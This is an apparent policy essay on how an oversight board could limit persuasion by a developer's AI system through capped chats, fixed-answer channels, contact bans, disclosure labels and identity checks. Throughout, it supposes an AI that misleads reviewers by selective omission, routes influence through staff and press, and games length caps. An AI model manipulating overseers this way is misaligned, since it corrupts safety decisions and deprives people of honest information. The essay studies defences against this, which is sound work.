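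Evidence on memory is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that personalisation often increases persuasion, but that one study found no benefit from tailoring single messages. Wiping the system's memory after each session probably makes little difference for a member who uses it once, but it could matter much more for staff who question it every week, because the system could not draw on earlier conversations with them.

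Having a weaker model reword the answer would remove emotional language and might neutralise some framing tricks. For example, it could replace "runs without a fault 99.5% of the time" with the number of hours spent in a fault state. But it can't restore the omitted heatwave results, because the weaker model has only the answer to work from.

Reviewers of chat logs have the same difficulty. In preliminary tests by Levy and colleagues, in which AI models played every part, AI judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on factual questions, but they failed when they could not see the documents behind the answers. For its log to be useful, the grid board needs to keep the developer's test data with the transcripts.

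### The experiment with a slowed AI

The best direct evidence for caps comes from the second of four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included 1,396 conversations with a slowed-down AI. Its targets, based on the elite debaters' habits, averaged 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The normal AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the slowed AI's lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

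The slower chats averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 for the normal AI, so people did not simply give up on them. But the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, so the cap seems to have worked mainly by cutting information. The cap also made the AI seem more human.

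The slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, the best group of humans in the study. The debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, so the slowed AI must have moved it by about the same amount. The normal AI did 4.2 points better, so cutting the length of replies by about four-fifths removed only about 30% of the persuasive effect.

A much tighter cap might reduce persuasion more, but the team tried only one setting. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so persuasion fell by 2.6 points per halving. If each further halving had the same effect, as the logarithmic pattern implies, the remaining 9.7 points would disappear at about one claim per conversation. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that no cap that still allows a real conversation would eliminate persuasion.

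Length and delay also changed together, so it is unclear which mattered. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a study of AI models persuading other AI models, found that longer messages generally persuaded better, with diminishing returns. This suggests that length mattered, although people may not respond as models do. Delay alone would restrict volume very little. One message every four minutes allows up to 15 an hour. At the normal AI's 294 words per message, that is 4,410 words, far more than in a typical uncapped chat in the experiment.

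The experiment also showed how hard it is to impose a cap by asking. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the team adjusted the target every day:

ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected, and ℓ is the new target. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, against a goal of 51, its next target would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. Adjusting the target this way was good enough for an experiment, where only the average mattered. A safety board should use its own software to reject any reply over the limit, since a persuader could keep its average down and still send long messages to the member with the deciding vote.

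### How narrow a channel can be and still be useful

The cap on replies has to cover the whole case. With six replies, the system can send a member 1,764 words at 294 words each, or 306 words at 51 words each. But if the cap applies to each conversation and members may start a new one every day, the system can send each member 18,360 words over the sixty-day comment period, even with 51-word replies.

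The board could go further and restrict the system to choosing from a list of answers. A choice among four options carries two bits of information, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the option. Six such answers carry 12 bits. If a writer has on average 32 plausible choices for each word, each word carries five bits and a 51-word reply carries 255 bits.

| Form of contact | Most that six replies can carry | What the board can learn |
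|---|---|---|
| Open chat | 1,764 words | Explanations, worked examples, answers to follow-ups |
| Capped chat | 306 words | Single facts, with room for a caveat or two |
| Four fixed options | 12 bits | Which of the board's own possibilities applies |

The main advantage of fixed options is that the board can decide in advance how to respond to each one. Suppose an engineer asks what happens if two power lines fail during a heatwave. The options might be that supply continues, that it stops for less than a minute, that it stops for longer, or that nobody has tested this. The board could agree beforehand that the last two answers will trigger a new test. However clever the system is, it can then only choose among answers the board has already considered, and can't invent a fifth that makes the test seem unnecessary.

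An AI system limited to fixed options can still choose a false answer. If the board has decided to believe whatever the system tells it, even a one-bit answer meaning "safe" settles the vote. Fixed options are safest for questions whose answers the board can check, and for questions where no single answer decides the case.

Narrower channels make advice worse as well as less persuasive. In an open chat, the system might explain that its heatwave forecast assumes normal demand for air conditioning, and an engineer might realise that this assumption is wrong. In 51 words there may be no room to mention the assumption, and with four options the engineer would learn about it only if she had already thought to ask. Engineers who don't yet know what to ask need an explanation most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that efforts to reduce manipulation could also make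 AI systems less useful.

A tight cap can even help a system that reports selectively. Suppose again that it has forty true findings. If it makes 37 claims, it can leave out only three, but if it makes 12, it has to leave out 28, and nobody could blame it for omitting the heatwaves. The board should therefore combine a cap on conversation with a right to demand complete data, such as every simulation result in a standard format. The proposal for AI companies would similarly restrict some outputs to mathematical proofs, computer code and scientific text. Proofs and code are easier to check than prose, but scientific text is a poor choice for the grid board because the developer's twelve-chapter safety analysis is already scientific text.

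### How well contact limits hold up

Like a complete ban on contact, a 51-word cap would still limit a far more capable persuader on the channel it covers. But the experiment's result might not hold, because a better persuader could make each of its 12 claims more relevant to the reader. The models in the experiment had no special training in brief persuasion, and a developer with a large contract at stake could train a model for it. The 0.0-point lead was measured with models from 2025 and 2026, so a board should not assume that 51 words is a safe limit.

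Software can enforce a word limit and save every message automatically, but other parts of the scheme depend on someone noticing that a friendly email, apparently from a retired engineer, came from an AI system, or that a seemingly harmless question about the timetable contains an argument. The board can rely less on people noticing such things by sending every message about the case through the same staff, whether or not it looks suspicious. However, this gives the staff considerable power over what members hear and makes them the obvious people to persuade.

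For the grid board, I would close the members' chat window completely. Members would lose little, because they could still send written questions through the two engineers and question the developer's staff at the public hearing. The engineers need answers longer than a 51-word cap allows to understand the system, so for them a limit on total contact hours, a wiped memory and a public transcript seem better than the cap. These measures would not affect the twelve chapters the members already have, which the same system largely wrote.

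## How influence moves to other channels when contact is limited

If the grid board closes its members' chat window, the developer can still talk to the board's engineers, brief reporters and pay for research. Channel substitution is the movement of influence from a closed route to an open one. A limit on contact achieves less as more influence moves this way.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the persuader has one unit of effort to use, such as a month of one team's work. Direct contact would raise a board member's support for approval by 10 points on a 100-point scale, while the same effort would raise it by 7 points through her staff or 4 through the press. A persuader with a free choice will talk to her directly. If the board bans direct contact completely, the persuader will turn to her staff, and its influence will fall only from 10 points to 7.

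Whether that reduction changes a member's vote depends on where she starts. If members vote yes above 50, one who starts at 42 would vote yes after a shift of 10 points but no after a shift of 7, while one who starts at 44 would vote yes after either.

The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the staff route. The original 7 is the result when staff are as easy to persuade as the member herself and pass on 70% of the effect. "Exposure" means the member finds out about the campaign, which cancels the gain and turns her 10 points against the developer.

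| Staff route | Staff (points) | Press (points) | Influence after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Staff pass on only half of the effect | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching staff takes twice the effort | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% chance of exposure | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Member trusts her staff far more than the developer | 12 | 4 | 12 |

Once the persuader gains less by going through staff than through the press, protecting staff further doesn't help the board. And if the member trusts her staff far more than she trusts the developer, the ban on direct contact has no effect, because the persuader would have gone through her staff anyway.

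The model also assumes that effort is scarce. This is true of human lobbyists, but an AI system could work on the member, her staff and the press all at once. If the three effects added up, the system would have 21 points of influence before the ban and 11 afterwards. The ban would remove almost half of its influence because the system was already making full use of the other channels and could not make up the loss there. In practice the effects probably overlap, because hearing the same argument three times does not triple its effect on the member. The ban would then remove a smaller share.

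### Campaign donations and charitable grants

*The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (Issacharoff and Karlan, 1999) argues that "political money, like water, has to go somewhere". In 1974, the US Congress limited both contributions to federal candidates and spending on their campaigns. Two years later, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions but struck down the limits on spending. Donors who had given the maximum could still pay for their own advertisements.

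Independent spending of this kind rose sharply in Wisconsin after contribution limits took effect there in 1994. In the state's 1998 Senate race, Russell Feingold voluntarily followed strict financial limits. When his opponent's advertising hurt him in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran a media campaign that helped him win.

These cases show that money moved, but not how much influence moved with it. Issacharoff and Karlan say that donors are reluctant to spend independently because it can annoy the candidate they want to help. If independent spending is worth less to donors, a limit on contributions could reduce their influence even if every dollar moved to independent spending. Issacharoff and Karlan worry more about where the money goes, because candidates and parties have to compromise across many issues, while an independent group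 can campaign on one issue and answer to nobody. A Wisconsin commission rejected tight limits on contributions made close to an election partly for this reason. The grid board could create a similar problem if it closed a chat window that produced full transcripts and the developer then started a press campaign that produced none.

Companies can also gain influence through organisations that seem independent of them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched the comments that companies and non-profits filed on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from large companies' foundations. In the year after a grant, the non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The comparison follows the same pairs over time, so it accounts for companies and non-profits that always work on similar issues. Grantees' comments were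 also more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment, although this shows only that the agency paid the company more attention, not that it changed the rule.

Companies may be buying comments, or they may be funding groups that already agree with them just as an issue comes up. Bertrand and colleagues note that the more innocent explanation requires very precise timing. Even if that explanation is correct, a regulator who doesn't know about the grants will think the company has more independent support than it does.

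The companies were free to comment themselves, so this case doesn't show influence moving to another channel after a ban. But it suggests that a message can be more effective when someone else delivers it, as in the last row of the table. A Monsanto executive, discussing grantees who would defend the company's pesticide Roundup, wrote that Monsanto should stay in the background "so as not to harm the credibility of the information".

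US companies' politically motivated charitable giving is 2.5 times their spending through political action committees, which fund candidates, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2019) found that corporate foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district once its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company.

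Shifts between channels are harder to measure in ordinary lobbying. US lobbyists have to report their clients, fees, topics and the agencies they approached, but not what they said or exactly whom they said it to. If registrations fall after Congress tightens the lobbying rules, as it did in 2007, people could be lobbying less or lobbying without registering, and the register can't show which.

### Limits on drug-company visits to doctors

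The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. It is also stronger, because researchers measured the decisions themselves. Between 2006 and 2012, 19 US academic medical centres restricted visits from drug-company sales representatives. Ian Larkin, George Loewenstein and colleagues compared prescribing by 2,126 doctors at these centres with prescribing by 24,593 similar doctors without such restrictions. Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had a market share of 19.3%. That share fell by 8.7%, or about 1.7 percentage points (Rea, 2017, *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*). Unpromoted drugs gained about 0.8 points.

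The drug companies may have tried to win these doctors back in other ways, such as advertising in journals. But market share fell despite any such attempts, so other channels did not fully replace the restricted contact. The restrictions were not randomly assigned, and Larkin acknowledged that the study could not definitively prove that they caused the change.

Stricter policies seem to have worked better. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that limited gifts, limited representatives' access to the buildings and specified how they would enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight centres with less complete policies. No centre banned visits, and the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Doctors also have to know the rules, but fewer than half of the clinical investigators interviewed at Stanford and the University of California,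 San Francisco, could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest policy, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest*.

These results may overstate how well contact limits would work against AI. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a review of research on drug marketing, concludes that digital tools extend sales representatives' reach but that personal relationships remain the main influence on what doctors intend to prescribe. It is hard for a representative to offer friendship or a free lunch through someone else. In the persuasion experiments, AI's advantage came mostly from supplying more information, which is easy to put in a document and forward. An AI system may therefore lose less influence than a sales representative does when contact limits force it to use another channel.

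Organisations and areas that restricted drug marketing also adopted new medicines less often and more slowly, according to *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review. The delay probably saved some money on drugs that were no better than the old ones, but it probably also kept some better treatments from patients.

### The people and tools around an official

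An official's staff are usually her closest source of information, since they choose documents for her, summarise them and draft her questions. Outside experts explain what she can't judge herself, and some hold grants from the companies they assess. Constituents write letters and come to meetings, and an elected official has good reason to listen to them. Journalists influence which risks seem urgent. Any of these people may use AI in their work, so one system could shape what several of them tell her even if nobody planned it.

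Using AI to draft comments can distort what constituents say. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written comments on proposed US rules, asked models to write as particular groups, such as a labour union. The resulting comments still focused mainly on procedure and economics, and they agreed most with those from government and industry. A union member who asks a chatbot to draft her comment on the grid may send the board something closer to the developer's view than to her own.

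AI can also influence an official through the software she uses, without holding a conversation with her. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists four tasks that AI can do for policymakers: collecting material, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting text. A tool that collects material affects which documents the official reads, and one that synthesises it affects what she thinks those documents have in common.

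### Consult, the British government's consultation tool

In 2025, the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to a call for evidence. Consult, an AI tool the UK government built, sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government said this helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

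Consult identifies common themes in the answers to each question. Officials review the list and can add, change or remove themes. The tool then assigns each answer to one or more themes. A dashboard shows officials how often each theme appears and lets them open the original answers. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the UK technology department's official record, no member of the public interacts with the tool and it makes no policy decisions. A ban on direct contact would probably not cover the tool, although it sorts the public's answers for the people who advise ministers.

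Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds each, so the experts can only have checked a sample. In a later trial on a consultation about disability benefits, a typical check of one answer took 19 seconds, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a report by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool. At that speed, the experts could have checked about 4,200 answers in 22 hours.

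The government reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool, because it is easier to match either of two groups than to match a specific one. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrongly added themes and has a maximum of 1. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. On these figures, the tool sorts answers about as well as people do.

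In the disability trial, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers. But they saw its choices before making their own, which probably made them more likely to agree. They added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so the tool missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones.

In the trial, the reviewers' corrections also moved each theme by an average of only half a place in the ranking. The Incubator for AI left out of this calculation any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, because rare themes would have little effect on the overall picture. That is reasonable for a survey of opinion but dangerous for a safety decision. If the grid board received 4,000 comments and only one, from a retired engineer, asked about heatwaves, that comment might be the most important of all, but its theme would fall far short of the 200 comments needed to reach 5%. *Can AI Truly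 Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) similarly found that every model tested represented minority views less well than other views when summarizing 1,000 opinions.

The water commission had a partial remedy. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and campaign groups sent in their own formats (Independent Water Commission, 2025, summary of responses). A detailed technical objection from an organisation would therefore have reached a human reader, but a member of the public who made the same point in an online form could be less sure that a person would read it.

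Nothing suggests that anyone used Consult to steer the water review. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) writes that the method of filtering becomes part of the decision-making system, which is why the tool matters for officials. When the innovation charity Nesta asked people about Consult, they worried that a model from a US company might bring political bias or undue influence, and they wanted more human checking on sensitive and local issues. The grid board would face a more serious version of this problem if its summarising software ran on the developer's own model, because the system would still be summarising its critics after the board closed the chat window.

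### Whether persuasion survives being passed on

The proposal to let only designated staff talk to new AI models assumes that someone persuaded by an AI will persuade the next person less effectively than the AI would. For this reason, the staff route is worth 7 points instead of 10 in the invented model. If each person in a chain passes on 70% of the effect, 4.9 points remain after two people and 3.4 after three.

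The assumption is plausible when persuasion depends on charm, timing or tailoring. Suppose the system wins over one of the board's engineers by being patient with her, raising the subject just after a blackout and answering her particular worry about operator training. She can't use the same approach on a board member who has different worries and has forgotten the blackout. Debaters in the expert comparison became little more persuasive after practising against the AI, which is some indirect evidence for this. But they were trying to learn a skill, while the engineer may only have to repeat a fact.

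People need little skill to pass on a good argument or a striking fact. If the system tells the engineer that the old controls failed on three nights last January, she can repeat this to a board member in one sentence, and it will be just as true and alarming as when she heard it. The proposal makes an exception for information that people would feel compelled to share. The engineer can also pass on a longer argument by attaching the system's full answer to her memo, so that the member reads the AI's own words with a colleague's endorsement.

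The system's omissions survive retelling better than its arguments do. The engineer may leave out 30% of the arguments when she passes them on, but she can't add heatwave results that the system never mentioned to her.

An intermediary can also correct a message. An engineer who knows that transformers overheat might ask about hot weather before she writes anything to the board. This is the best reason to put a person between the AI and the official, but it works only if she notices what the message leaves out. A far more persuasive AI might be better at choosing true facts that are easy to repeat and don't prompt such questions, so the board shouldn't assume that an intermediary will always weaken the AI's influence.

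### Which channels a rule can cover

The board can apply its contact rule to everyone it employs or pays, including engineers, contractors and hired experts. The two engineers who question the system would be exempt, but their transcripts would be public. US campaign finance law has similar rules for "conduits", who pass on money for someone else. Ansari (2016), in *Judicial Standards for the Anti Circumvention Rationale in Campaign Finance*, warns that such rules are hard to enforce because evasion is subtle and the incentive for it is strong. The board should expect some contact to go unnoticed, but a few dozen staff are easier to supervise than a nation's donors.

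The board also controls its own software, so it can refuse any summarising tool that uses an applicant's model. It can also have an engineer read every technical submission in full. It may not need a tool at all, since one person reading 250 words a minute would finish the 4,000 comments in about 53 hours if they averaged 200 words. Reading 400,000 comments would take more than two and a half years of full-time work, and the board would have to rely on software or samples.

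Outside groups are harder to regulate fairly. The board could require anyone who files evidence to disclose money received from the applicant or its rivals. Groups could still say what they liked, and members could judge how independent their support was. The board could also require its written decision to rest only on evidence in the public file, where the other parties can challenge it. A newspaper article could still influence a member, but she would have to find support in the file for any point she took from it.

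Journalists, independent academics and residents must remain free to speak about the case, and members must remain free to read what they write. McGinnis (2016), in *Neutral Principles*, objects to campaign finance limits because the arguments for them would also let legislators regulate the press or academics for having disproportionate influence. Issacharoff and Karlan similarly ask what reformers would do about a media owner such as Rupert Murdoch, who can favour one side in his own outlets. The same objection applies to the grid case, where the developer's AI might give a reporter true stories about failures of the old controls. A rule that stopped the board from reading those stories would also stop it from reading the work of the reporter who discovered that the safety analysis had left out the heatwaves.

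## Disclosing that a submission was generated by AI

Residents and outside groups must remain free to write to the grid board, so contact rules can't keep AI-written material out of the public file. A disclosure rule would allow this material but require it to be labeled as AI-generated.

A disclosure rule could help in three ways. It could prompt board members to look harder at a labelled document. It could let the board give less weight to the number of comments, if labels show that 2,000 of them came from one campaign rather than from 2,000 residents. It could also make someone accountable, because the board can penalise a person who signs a false statement about where a document came from.

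### What current rules require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1159 on September 30, 2026, after both houses passed it with no votes against. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), changes seven state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and planning. Terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in those laws no longer include AI systems. Agencies therefore don't have to answer an AI system's request for records within ten days or give it three minutes to speak at a meeting. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a human contacted an agency. It has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

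The law doesn't require labels, and it sets no penalty for breaking the ban. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Companies may also still file AI-written analysis under their own names, as the developer in the grid case did.

Agencies may check for AI with a "disclosure verification tool", which another California law requires AI providers to offer. The law also requires providers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems create, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). These duties do not cover text, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out, although the law's definition of a provider includes companies that make text generators.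 The tools might catch a faked video of a resident testifying, but a written comment will usually have no mark for them to find.

The Administrative Conference of the United States advised federal agencies on computer-generated comments before ChatGPT was released. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) distinguished three problems that agencies often confuse: thousands of real people sending the same letter, software writing a letter that expresses nobody's view, and someone signing a letter with a stranger's name. It suggested that agencies group identical comments with software, flag any they identify as computer-generated, and let people disown comments filed in their names. Grouping works only if the comments resemble one another, and AI can easily word each one differently.

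Courts also want disclosure because some lawyers have filed AI-written briefs citing cases that don't exist. The Federal Court of Canada's notice *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document with AI-generated content. It exempts documents in which AI only suggested changes to a person's own text, and the court promises not to hold the declaration itself against the party making it. In the United States, the Fifth Circuit appeals court proposed a similar certificate but dropped the idea in 2024, reminding lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

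### Labels as a warning to the reader

Officials have treated unlabelled AI letters much like human ones since well before the current models. *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) describes a 2020 field experiment in which about 7,000 US state legislators received about 32,000 emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI emails. The experiment did not measure effects on votes, but the result suggests that legislators' offices could not, or did not, screen out machine-written letters.

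A label would at least tell officials that AI wrote what they were reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing this makes a message less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message in which GPT-4o argued for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message and another that a human policy expert had. They told a third group nothing about the author.

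The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The AI label made no detectable difference to this effect (+0.11 points compared with no label, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96). The label might have reduced the effect by up to 1.7 points, or less than a fifth, but a much larger reduction is unlikely. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was.

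Age was the one exception. Older readers responded less to a message with an AI label than to one with a human label, and the gap grew by an estimated 3.1 points with age. This could matter for a safety board, whose members are probably older than most survey participants. But age was one of five characteristics that Gallegos and colleagues checked, and the result compares an AI label with a human expert label. A disclosure rule would leave human-written comments unlabelled, so the comparison with no label is more relevant.

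The experiment used only one message per policy, and the researchers chose topics on which few people had firm opinions. Their label also called the AI an "expert", which could have reassured some readers. No participant saw a label such as "the applicant's own AI system wrote this". Such a label would disclose the applicant's interest as well as the use of AI, and might make readers more suspicious.

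Research on conflicts of interest gives reason to doubt that disclosure would be enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. The guessers earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the guess was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers this. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses averaged about $18 instead of $17 and were less accurate.

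Disclosure can backfire in this way for two reasons. First, advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel that the warning has made exaggeration fair. Second, people who know that advice is biased still don't know by how much, and they find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Judging the safety of a power grid is very different from guessing the value of coins in a jar, and a board has more time and expertise than the guessers had. But a board member who learns that AI wrote the safety analysis is in a similar position. If the analysis has lowered her estimate of the risk from 8% to 4%, she can't tell from the label whether to raise it to 5%, 8% or 12%.

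Labels may also make unlabelled documents look more trustworthy than they are. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the sponsor of a 2026 amendment to California's marking law warned that visible labels imply that "unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect", whether or not either is true. The amendment removed the duty to offer users a visible label. Members of the grid board might check unlabelled comments less carefully, which would help a campaign that had ignored the rule.

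An AI label therefore offers little protection as a warning, even against models from 2024. It would offer less against a far more capable persuader, because the text would be more convincing but the label would be the same. A label also cannot reveal the missing heatwave results.

### Two consultations and 110,000 messages

Giving less weight to the number of responses seems a more practical aim. In late 2023, the British government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and restrict vapes. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks and removed 90,835 as the work of bots, according to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). Nason Maani of Edinburgh University and Anna Gilmore of Bath University later analysed the case in the journal *Tobacco Control*. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid To Stop* reports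 that all but two of the bot responses chose the same option, against restrictions on disposable vapes.

Among the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions. If every genuine respondent answered that question, including the bots would have made support appear to be about 19%. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) reports that the researchers thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign but could not establish who organised it.

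Several news reports called these AI bots, but the government referred only to "automated programmes". TRT Haber's Turkish report *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı* says the bots gave only multiple-choice answers, which a simple script can do without AI. A rule about disclosing AI might not have applied to them, and their operator would have been unlikely to obey it.

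Officials caught the bots because the operation was crude. The submitted data didn't match the path a person takes through the online form. Many responses were exact copies, and they arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Better writing would have fixed only the copying, so it would not have been enough to hide the campaign. An AI agent that filled in the form page by page, varied its answers and used thousands of addresses might have avoided all three signs. Maani expects similar campaigns to become harder to detect, according to UA.News' *AI bots submitted 76% of responses on UK vape ban*.

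In the other case, in Southern California, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 emailed comments opposing the rules, bearing the names of real people. It usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. The Los Angeles Times reported that a public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign and said he had used CiviClick, a platform that advertises itself as AI-powered. CiviClick maintains that it did not use AI in this campaign, though it offers AI to clients. Its chief executive said he could not share how the comments were generated or how the platform had found the people whose names were on them.

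District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written. A letter from supporters of SB 1159 described this number as "many", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Three denials in a small sample can't show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who denied writing letters in a similar campaign aimed at the Bay Area's air district. The business group behind that campaign also denied using AI.

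People inside the South Coast district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. If two of the seven opponents had voted for the rules, the rules would have had a majority. But one member gave the cost to households as her reason, and even an honest member may not know how much the emails affected her. The board may have seen a forged campaign, a real one with careless record-keeping, or a mixture. A statement that AI wrote the letters would not have shown which it was, since people can use AI to write genuine letters and can forge letters without it.

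Campaigns could produce huge numbers of responses before AI. An earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging drew more than 668,000, almost all from organised campaigns, according to El Litoral's *Cigarrillos electrónicos*, an Argentine report on the *Tobacco Control* study. Many of the people who signed those responses may have agreed with them.

For a safety decision, not counting comments at all is the most reliable way to discount their volume, because ten thousand comments calling the grid system safe do not make it safer. If the board's staff list each separate point without noting how often it appeared, a mass of comments can still waste their time but can't create an impression of public support. Elected bodies can't do this as easily, because they have good reason to care how many people object to a new fee on furnaces.

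### How honest use of AI dilutes the label

Suppose a legislature wants to count comments and receives equal numbers of genuine comments and campaign comments. If a share *g* of the genuine comments and a share *c* of the campaign comments carry an AI label, the chance that a labelled comment comes from the campaign is *c*/(*c* + *g*).

If half of all comments come from a campaign, and 90% of campaign comments and 10% of genuine ones are labelled as AI-generated, then a labelled comment is 90% likely to come from the campaign. As more residents use AI to write their comments, more genuine comments will carry the label. Once 90% of both groups carry it, the probability falls to 50%, the same as it would be without labels.

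| Situation | Genuine comments labelled | Campaign comments labelled | Chance that a labelled comment is from the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few residents use AI | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Half of residents use AI | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| Nearly everyone uses AI | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Half of residents use AI, and the campaign hides its use | 50% | 5% | 9% |

In the last row, an official who distrusts labelled comments will mostly be distrusting honest residents. This is likely because a campaign that wants to look spontaneous has far more to gain from lying than residents who follow the rule do.

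Setting aside every comment with an AI label is a mistake that does more harm as more people use AI. Suppose the grid board does this with 4,000 comments, half of them genuine and half from a campaign. While few genuine commenters use AI, it removes 1,800 campaign comments and loses 200 genuine ones. Once nearly everyone uses AI, it still removes 1,800 campaign comments but also loses 1,800 genuine ones. The lost comments would probably include a retired engineer's warning about heatwaves that she had asked a chatbot to tidy up.

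A narrower label would help a little. If it followed the Canadian court's distinction between text that AI generated and text that AI merely improved, some residents' comments would not be labelled. But people who talk through an idea with a chatbot may not know which category their comment belongs in, and nobody else can check.

Asking respondents about their interests will stay useful for longer than asking whether they used AI. The British tobacco consultation required everyone to declare any direct or indirect links to the tobacco industry, and 307 respondents declared links. The UK government summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding policy, because an international treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry. This declaration won't lose its meaning as an AI label would, because the spread of a technology doesn't give ordinary people links to tobacco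 companies. It also had a fixed consequence, so nobody had to judge how much to discount each response.

The question still depended on honest answers and did not cover links to the vaping industry. When a House of Commons committee took evidence on the resulting bill in 2024, it did not require anyone to declare industry links. It received 56 written submissions. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* used public information to identify 31 submissions from organisations with known links to the tobacco or nicotine industries.

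The grid board has to consider what the developer says about its own system, so it can't copy the British consequence. It can still ask the British question by widening the disclosure of payments from the applicant and its rivals to include who supplied a resident's text or asked her to write. The board would learn more from the answers than from a label saying that she had used a chatbot.

### Identity checks and the people they exclude

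An agency could also check that each commenter exists. It might ask for an official login, proof of address or a code sent to the commenter's phone. The Bay Area's air district has indicated that it may replace emailed comments with a website, which would make these checks easier to add.

Identity checks make forgery harder, but they exclude some of the people an agency most needs to hear from. California's open-meeting law for local bodies lets people comment without giving a name or address. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed SB 1159, argued that officials could not accurately tell human comments from AI-generated ones without violating commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition, which defends free speech and access to records, feared that an agency might declare an inconvenient person to be an AI and ignore her request. In the grid case, the person most likely to know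 about the missing heatwave results is one of the developer's engineers, and she might say nothing if she had to log in under her real name.

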